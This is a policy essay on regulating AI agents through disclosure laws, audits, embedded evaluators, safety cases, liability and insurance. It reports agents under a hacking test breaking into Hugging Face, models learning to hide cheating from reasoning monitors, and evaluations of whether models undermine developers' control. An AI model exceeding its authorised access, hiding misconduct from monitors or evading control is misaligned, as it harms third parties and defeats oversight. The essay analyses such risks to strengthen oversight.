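| No penalties in training for what a model writes in its reasoning | Training records, including what the graders saw | Very little, because a model that has learned to hide cheating looks honest |
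| Monitoring of agents that the company uses internally | A list of those agents, and the monitors' alerts | Nothing, because the agents aren't on sale |

The inspector also needs to know that the agent she examined is the one in use. She can check by comparing the hashes of the two versions. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. But the clinics could add a payment tool the day after the inspection, so a rule about permissions requires a continuing record of changes as well as an inspection before sale.

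### What developers disclose without a law

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. The sample contained 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 products for automating office work. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including 8 about safety, evaluation and social impact. They read documents and tried some demos, but didn't test how the agents behaved.

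Researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself. Most of the others run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and a report on that model gives little information about the tools and permissions another company has added.

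The researchers found that developers had documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but a sandbox for only nine. Seven agents had published identifiers that websites could verify, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer did nothing. HubSpot, for example, says that a security firm tried to break into its agents, but not what the firm found. Large customers may see such results privately before they sign a contract, but strangers whom the agent might harm can't see them. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four agents. They conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their counts omit agents that only write code and agents that companies keep for internal use, so they don't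 measure disclosure about either.

Mandatory and voluntary ways to get more information differ in who pays, what the checker can see and what happens if the result is bad.

| Mechanism | Who pays | Access | After a bad finding | Does it examine architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports | The developer | What the developer writes | Fines for breaking the reporting law or the framework | Only if the developer describes it |
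| Independent audits, as in the federal FRONTIER Act bill | The developer | Evidence about the developer's framework | Depends on the regulator, which could impose emergency restrictions | As far as the framework covers it |
| European Commission powers | The public, for the Commission's own evaluations | Documents, the model and its source code | Fines, restrictions or a recall | Yes, mainly the model |
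| Embedded evaluators | Varies; METR takes no payment | Internal tools, records and staff, within agreed limits | Publication | Partly |
| Safety cases | The developer | The developer's argument and evidence | Depends on whether a law requires approval | If the argument relies on it |

### Published frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send California summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which is useful because employees can see things that developers don't publish.

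SB 53 can make a developer's promise about design enforceable, though it doesn't prescribe a design. If a company's framework says that monitors will watch every hacking test, running a test without them would break the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's threshold for large developers.

Enforceable promises also give companies a reason to promise less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". A kinder explanation is that a company wants to set goals it can miss without a fine. In both cases, the state can enforce only what is in the compliance framework.

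Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but this doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, and they hurt nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the most serious known incident of the year. Requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to another company's systems would close this gap.

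New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The shorter deadline helps only once the company knows about the incident. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the July attack eight days after it began, so a report made within 72 hours of that flag could have come as late as 11 days after the attack began.

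### Independent audits

Illinois legislators included annual independent audits in SB 315, starting in 2028. Anthropic backed SB 315, as well as SB 53 and RAISE, according to The Decoder. An audit's value depends on the question the auditor has to answer, and a bill in Congress separates two possible questions.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. The newsletter essay *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes its tiers. A large developer would publish a framework and undergo an annual audit to check whether it had followed that framework. A very large developer is one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. It would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good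 enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when the company used its models internally.

The second question is much more useful for controlling design. If the medical supplier's framework called for reviewing 5 percent of accounts, the supplier would pass the first kind of audit by doing so. Only the second kind would let an auditor object that 5 percent was too few.

Under both kinds of check, the developer would hire the organisation that judges it. This arrangement can produce false reports, as Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed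 fee from a central fund, and remeasured some of the same chimneys. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The same changes would only partly work for AI, because a second auditor can check a chimney's emissions more easily than the adequacy of a safety framework. Random assignment and fixed fees could still work, since they don't require an agreed measure of safety. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Department of Commerce license verifiers, and it includes rules on conflicts of interest. Congress's audit office would study the verification market every year, including its capacity, barriers to entry and the verifiers' independence.

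Two California bills from 2025 also tried to create a market for trustworthy auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that people could report auditors' misconduct to it. This would make a bad reputation easier to discover, but developers would still choose their auditors. SB 813, as first written, had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would have made certification more valuable, giving developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

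A shortage of inspectors is the greater concern in the newsletter essay. If only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the delay could be as restrictive as a ban. The bill's high thresholds exempt start-ups from verification, so the main danger is that a few giant developers would depend on a few verifiers, and each side would have reason not to offend the other.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who thinks third-party audits are insufficient, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Developers would then not be hiring their own auditors, but the government is short of reviewers too. *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer in June 2026, reports that he knew nobody in the administration with experience in frontier AI. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic,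 but senior officials fired him within days.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, they give the Commission's AI Office a report that includes a general description of the model's architecture and training. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

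Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

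These powers would let an inspector examine most of what she needs to check a rule about a model's training, but they are weaker for the rest of an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that authority is divided between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, which complicates jurisdiction over agents and may delay a response. They also doubt that occasional checks are enough for systems that act continuously, and the AI Office's shortage of technical staff would make more frequent checks difficult.

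The Act also leaves a gap for agents that companies use only internally. Its rules apply to models on the EU market, and its recitals generally exclude models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that the rules didn't cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Evaluators inside the company

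Embedded evaluators can examine models that a company never releases. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Both companies also signed a White House accord that month, which included a broader pledge to use external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees can speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the structure of the model itself). The researchers can examine much of the software and monitoring around the model, but they might be unable to verify compliance with a rule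 that prohibited, for example, models built to reason in numbers instead of words.

Not every evaluator gets this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier, and Anthropic can't veto its findings.

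OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

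OpenAI says that assessors will receive source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires them. Evaluators who test only the finished product don't see these materials. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the most serious. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen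 the arrangements. But the people who handled the July security alert at OpenAI didn't know how serious another team's discovery in May had been, and an evaluator who could speak only to them might never have heard about the discovery.

Trade secrets create a similar problem, because details of how a company trains a model can be both valuable to rivals and necessary for judging its risks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI can also request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it.

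Anthropic and OpenAI both let their evaluators discuss the restrictions in public. METR can say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, and Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. This discourages unreasonable secrecy, but readers still don't see the evidence. A law could require the evaluator to give the full report in confidence to a regulator with the power to act on it.

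METR avoids the usual conflict of interest by taking no payment, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it depends on developers for free access to their models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. An unpaid evaluator that angers a company can still lose access. Legislators could remove this pressure by giving a regulator, not the developer, the power to choose or dismiss evaluators.

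Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice, and that six people can't audit a frontier developer. The July investigation of OpenAI supports him. Three researchers had six days, or about 144 working hours between them, but reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would have taken 194 hours. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged significantly less reliable than human researchers.

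More evaluators would be hard to find. If ten developers each had two models a year reviewed, and each review took six people four months, the work would require 40 full-time evaluators, more than METR employs.

Bank examiners also have a regulator's legal authority behind them, while an embedded evaluator can only publish. That authority helps only if the regulator uses it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had found problems but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

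### Safety cases

In a safety case, like those Britain requires for oil platforms, a developer argues that its system is safe enough to train or use. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. It has to defend the whole argument, so a reviewer can object to a danger that no specific rule mentions.

For the clinics' narrow agent, the main claim might be that a single mistaken order can't cost more than $5,000 without human approval. That would depend on three smaller claims: the ordering tool rejects larger orders, the agent has no other way to pay, and it can't alter the tool. An engineer could check all three against the code and permissions. For the broad agent, the same claim would have to depend on the model behaving well.

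Apollo will test four claims about powerful agents at OpenAI: that training didn't encourage the models to undermine control, that strong tests don't provoke them into trying, that they haven't tried in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. If the conclusion depended on all four, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 66 percent chance. But the last claim partly backs up the first, because reliable monitoring of the models' reasoning would matter most if training had gone wrong. A reviewer therefore has to work out which claims are essential and which are backups.

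The closest thing so far to an independently reviewed safety case is Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR assessed both its argument and the redactions. In a review of an earlier report, METR also used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Criticising the developer's argument takes less work than building a separate one, but it lets the developer decide where the reviewer starts looking.

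A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with advice from an outside company. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Developers could likewise assume a new agent is safe because earlier ones caused little harm.

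In Britain, an offshore operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. METR, an outside evaluator, has no comparable power to stop Anthropic from using a model. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's November proposals include mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. The requirement would cover agents that are never sold, but thezvi doubts that a law could specify such assessments in a way that Meta or xAI couldn't game.

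In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators try to disprove a developer's safety claims as well as confirm them. This would have been a good defence against the Nimrod error, since someone would have had the job of showing that the aircraft was dangerous. Apollo adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A regulator could give the findings more influence by requiring developers to answer the evaluator's objections before they train or deploy an agent.

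## Liability and insurance

Liability law gives a developer a reason to build a safer agent without specifying how. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its agents cause can compare the cost of each safeguard with the damages it would avoid, and usually knows more about both than a legislator does. Senator Josh Hawley predicted at a hearing on September 30, 2026, that companies would develop and train their models more carefully if they knew they would be liable for what their agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

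### How a court comes to judge a design

Suppose the clinics' broad purchasing agent replaces their usual gloves with cheaper latex ones. A patient with a latex allergy nearly dies and sues the developer.

Under negligence law, a person injured by an AI agent has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. To decide whether care was reasonable, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm. A favourable audit could help the developer show that it was careful.

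Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm its agent causes, however careful the developer was. Courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court might never think of, such as changing what a model learns in training. But it makes them pay for accidents that no sensible precaution would have prevented.

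Design-defect law focuses on the product instead of the developer's conduct. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The patient's expert might propose that the agent ask for approval before substituting one medical product for another. The court would then consider the cost of adding that step, how much it would have reduced the agent's usefulness, and whether it would have prevented this injury. The $5,000 spending limit would be irrelevant because the latex gloves were cheaper.

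The court would therefore examine the agent's architecture, much as a legislature does when it writes a design rule. The court has the advantage of a real accident to study, and it doesn't need to define "agent" or set a training compute threshold. But it acts only after someone has been hurt, when the missing precaution may look more obvious than it did beforehand, and another jury could reach a different conclusion about the same design.

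The test works better for the software around a model than for the model itself. An engineer can add an approval step to a copy of the agent and show that it blocks the latex order. The patient might need the developer's data and millions of dollars' worth of computing to show that different training would have prevented the order.

The test also works badly for the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues want to ban. If nobody knows how to build a safe one, the plaintiff may have no reasonable alternative to propose. The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, might help her. Under the bill, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, she could also argue that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't expressly define. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had not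 become law by early December 2026.

The AI LEAD Act would also classify AI systems as products. American courts haven't settled whether they are, though in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). Even if an agent is a product, American product liability law generally covers injuries and damage to other property, not purely financial losses. A dispute over the clinics' $32,000 glove order would therefore usually be about their contract with the developer.

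### When a safer design pays

Suppose a firm's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. A safer design costs $3 million a year and cuts that chance to 0.2 percent. This lowers the expected harm from $5 million a year to $1 million, so society gains $4 million a year at a cost of $3 million. If the firm is strictly liable and can pay in full, its expected liability falls by the same $4 million, so it adopts the design.

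Now suppose the firm has only $200 million. It can't lose more than that, so the safer design saves it 0.8 percent of $200 million, or $1.6 million. The firm declines the safer design, and its victims bear the other $300 million if the accident happens. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

| Per year | Existing design | Safer design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
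| Expected harm to everyone | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Firm's expected payments, with assets of $200 million | $2 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Premium for $500 million of cover, priced by design | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Premium if the insurer can't tell the designs apart | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |

The premiums in the table include no overheads or profit, and the last row assumes that half of the insured firms use each design.

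The firm adopts the safer design under strict liability only if it has at least $375 million to lose. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $300 million if courts treat the safer design as reasonable care, because a firm that adopts it then owes nothing if an accident still happens. A firm with $200 million to lose would not adopt the safer design under either rule.

Compulsory insurance could change the firm's decision. If the law required $500 million of cover and the insurer based the premium on the design, the firm would save $4 million in premiums by spending $3 million on a more governable design. Victims would also have an insurer to compensate them.

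This depends on whether the insurer can tell the two designs apart. If it can't, it charges every firm the same average premium, and a firm that spends money on safety gets no discount. Insurance then weakens the incentive to be safe for firms that could have paid for the harm themselves. An insurer needs much the same access to code, permissions and records as an inspector, but it risks its own money if it misjudges a design. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured.

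The required cover also has to be high enough. If the law required only $100 million, the firm would still be liable for the rest of the harm, up to its own $200 million. The safer design would then save it $2.4 million, made up of $0.8 million in premiums and $1.6 million in expected payments, so the firm would still decline. Legislators and regulators can also set a minimum and then fail to raise it. The federal minimum for most American trucking firms that carry ordinary freight across state lines has been $750,000 since 1985.

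### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but Dickinson Wright lists many older laws that could apply. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. It generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was hacking.

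Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make people or companies that knowingly run an agent liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop violations. The bill had not become law by early December.

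A court applying the developers' duty would have to judge how the system was designed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI couldn't have denied knowing that its agents might hack, because it was testing them for that ability. The court would have had to decide whether a sandbox that OpenAI believed was secure counted as a reasonable safeguard when nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning.

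The words "had reason to know" prevent a developer from protecting itself by never testing for hacking ability. They also make the bill harsh for a criminal law, because executives might face prison over a danger they failed to notice. When Hawley outlined his plans in September, he spoke only of prosecuting companies that knew what their agents could do.

*Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), from the conservative website RedState, objects that the people who commit a crime should be liable for it, and compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal orders an agent to steal data, but not when an agent breaks into a company nobody told it to attack, which leaves no criminal to hold liable.

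On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help a patient injured by latex gloves.

Plaintiffs are already suing OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. Dickinson Wright describes two of the suits. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, he wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Such an order would in effect impose a design rule on one developer.

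### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It imposes a form of strict liability, under which the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have to write them into their own law.

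A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes it was defective. A design rule in the AI Act could therefore help decide a damages case, although the Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet.

The Directive also makes claims about complex technology easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the product's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

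A developer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence might cover the developer of an agent that behaved well in every test, so it could protect developers in the cases where testing is least reliable.

The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination alone, or damage to property used only for work. The clinics' patient could claim under it, but a person who received a false debt demand or a company hacked by an agent could not recover the losses they would usually suffer. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive to help people sue over AI under national negligence law, which might have helped some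 of them. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Contracts that pass the risk to customers

Legislators are trying to make developers pay, but at least one large provider wants to shift liability to its customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that the provider, which it doesn't name, updated its commercial terms to make a business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

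Such a term doesn't bind the injured patient, who never signed the contract, so she could still sue the developer. But if the contract also required the clinics to reimburse the developer, the clinics might end up paying for harm caused by a design they had no part in choosing.

There are good reasons to make customers bear some of the loss. The clinics decide whether the agent uses the manager's login and the company card, and they would be careless about both if they expected no consequences. American law already tends to hold businesses responsible for what their software does. Dickinson Wright notes that contracts made by "electronic agents" can bind a company in nearly every state, even if no person reviewed them. In Canada, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer in 2024 and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself.

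However, the clinics can't retrain the model or add an approval step that the product doesn't support. They would need to understand the risk and bargain over it, which a bank can do more easily than a group of clinics. Liability affects design most when it falls on whoever can fix the fault most cheaply. That would be the developer for the missing approval step and the clinics for the shared login.

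Legislators can restrict contracts that limit liability. The EU Directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, and one title of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* targets "unconscionable liability limitations".

### What insurers cover

Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to write general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer AI exclusions. WR Berkley proposed one that would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

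Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering a policy, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that covers losses from malfunctioning AI tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and tests of whether the agents meet it. This approach comes closest to a premium that depends on design, but the market is too new for anyone to know whether insurers can predict which agents will fail.

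Insurers are especially worried that one fault will affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a claim this year. Expected claims are $10 million. If the failures are unrelated, total claims will almost never exceed $25 million. If all the businesses use the same model and any fault affects all of them, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion.

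Even the largest developers have had limited cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. A $300 million policy would pay for 0.1 percent of a $300 billion loss, the scale of damage Amodei fears from a swarm of agents.

### Proof, delay and catastrophe

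An agent's harmful action may result from the model, the software around it, the customer's permissions or an attacker's hidden instruction, and each company involved can blame the others. In the example of the safer design, a firm that could pay damages in full would still reject that design if victims could prove fewer than 75 percent of their cases. Logs help a victim find the cause and give her evidence against the developer, so liability alone can discourage a company from keeping good records. This is a reason to combine liability with a legal duty to keep them.

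Small losses are a related problem because few people will sue over them. A wrong debt demand from the medical supplier costs the recipient $600. Stopping one more of these demands costs the supplier $543 in reviewers' time and saves it $100 in its own losses. The supplier would therefore review every account only if at least 74 percent of recipients recovered their $600 from it. If only 10 percent did, it would review just the riskiest 5 percent of accounts. Class actions, fixed statutory damages or a regulator that sued on recipients' behalf could narrow the gap between what recipients lose and what the supplier pays them.

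Delay also weakens the incentive. A company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year values $4 million payable in four years at about $2.7 million, which is less than the cost of the safer design. Courts can offset this by adding interest, but they can't do much about managers who expect to leave before the payment is due, or about a design that spreads to thousands of customers before the first verdict.

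No company could pay for the largest harms, and compulsory insurance only partly solves this because the amount insurers can pay is also limited. American nuclear law makes reactor operators share the cost of a major accident. Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute, which raises the money available to about $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would give each one a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, so operators have no financial stake in damage above the cap.

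Another solution, which the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024, is to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. Suppose a design flaw causes a $1 million accident 1,000 times as often as it causes a $500 billion catastrophe. Each small accident then corresponds to $500 million of expected catastrophic harm, and a court could add that amount as punitive damages. The developer would pay before a catastrophe that might put it out of business.

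Weil's proposal gives companies a strong reason to fix the causes of near misses, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened. The award would also be 500 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Congress could try to avoid that limit by setting a penalty in a statute. If no smaller accidents preceded a catastrophe, Weil's method would give courts no occasion to award damages for the risk.

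### Small developers

Liability may also keep small firms out of the market. RedState expects heavy penalties to have a chilling effect while the United States is competing with China, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. A large developer can employ lawyers and survive losing a case, but the twelve-person firm whose agent runs online shops could go bankrupt defending a suit it would have won.

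If a firm can't afford the required insurance because its agent is dangerous, keeping the agent off the market protects people who would otherwise bear the losses from its mistakes. But if the premium is high only because insurers have too little data, the requirement excludes a safe product. Legislators could reduce this problem by tying the required cover to what an agent can do. An agent that can only draft orders would need much less cover than one that pays suppliers day and night, and a small firm could lower its premium by giving its agent narrower permissions.

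## Public funding, procurement and taxes

Liability makes a dangerous agent more expensive for its developer. A government can also make a governable agent more profitable by funding the research behind it, buying it, or taxing the alternatives.

### How money changes what companies invent

The economist Daron Acemoglu developed the theory of directed technical change, in which companies choose research projects based on expected earnings. Prices, subsidies and market size therefore affect which technologies companies develop. In 2004, he and Joshua Linn tested this on medicines, using changes in the age of the American population to estimate changes in the potential market for each type of drug. When that market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type grew by about 4 percent.

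Past research also matters because it makes further work in the same direction more productive. In 2012 Acemoglu and three colleagues used this idea to argue for early climate policy. A similar calculation works for agents. Suppose a developer can assign a team each year to one of two projects that cost the same. A year spent removing approvals would initially earn $30 million, and a year spent building better logs and undo functions would earn $24 million. Each year spent on one project raises the earnings from another year of the same project by 10 percent.

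A government that started now would have to cover a gap of $6 million in the first year, $3.6 million in the second and about $1 million in the third. After that, the developer would earn more from logs and undo functions than from removing approvals, and the subsidy could stop, having cost about $11 million in total. If the government waited three years while the developer worked on removing approvals, closing the gap would take six years and about $54 million. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect and why delay is expensive.

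Acemoglu has applied the theory to AI and jobs. According to *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), Acemoglu thinks developers have put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping them. Some of the resulting technology is "so-so automation", which is good enough for companies to adopt but barely raises productivity.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) asks which innovations a government should encourage to help workers, and gives the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive. The 2026 version finds that steering technology is worth more when social safety nets work badly, because a government that could cheaply compensate everyone who lost income would have less reason to influence what companies invent. It also finds that once technology has devalued labour enough, redistribution becomes the better policy.

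The argument about compensation also applies to governability. Liability law serves as the safety net, and where it works, governments have less need to steer research. Steering matters most for harms too large for any developer to pay for, and for a permanent loss of control over AI, which money couldn't undo.

The goals of labour-friendly AI and governable AI can still conflict. A purchasing agent with a spending limit, its own credential and a perfect log could replace the whole purchasing office, while an assistant that leaves every decision to the staff might keep no records. A subsidy for labour-friendly AI would therefore not reliably produce governable AI.

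### Scientist AI

The best-funded public attempt to change the direction of AI research is based on "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the *Science* article on long-term planning agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, describes the proposal and argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and few ways to act.

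*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. The first step is to label the training data. If a supplier's website calls some gloves latex-free, the system records that the supplier made the claim on a certain date, and treats "the gloves are latex-free" as a separate statement that may be true or false.

Developers then train a model called the Predictor to estimate how likely such statements are, given all the evidence. A language model learns which words tend to come next, so it can pick up the goals and deceptions of the people who wrote its training text. The Predictor should instead learn to explain why people wrote what they did. A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that bear on the answer, such as "the supplier uses one description for two products". The Predictor estimates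 the probability of each, which gives people a chain of reasoning to inspect.

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. The Predictor can forecast that an answer would cause a panic, but it gets no reward for causing or preventing one. Reinforcement learning on real-world results would break this rule.

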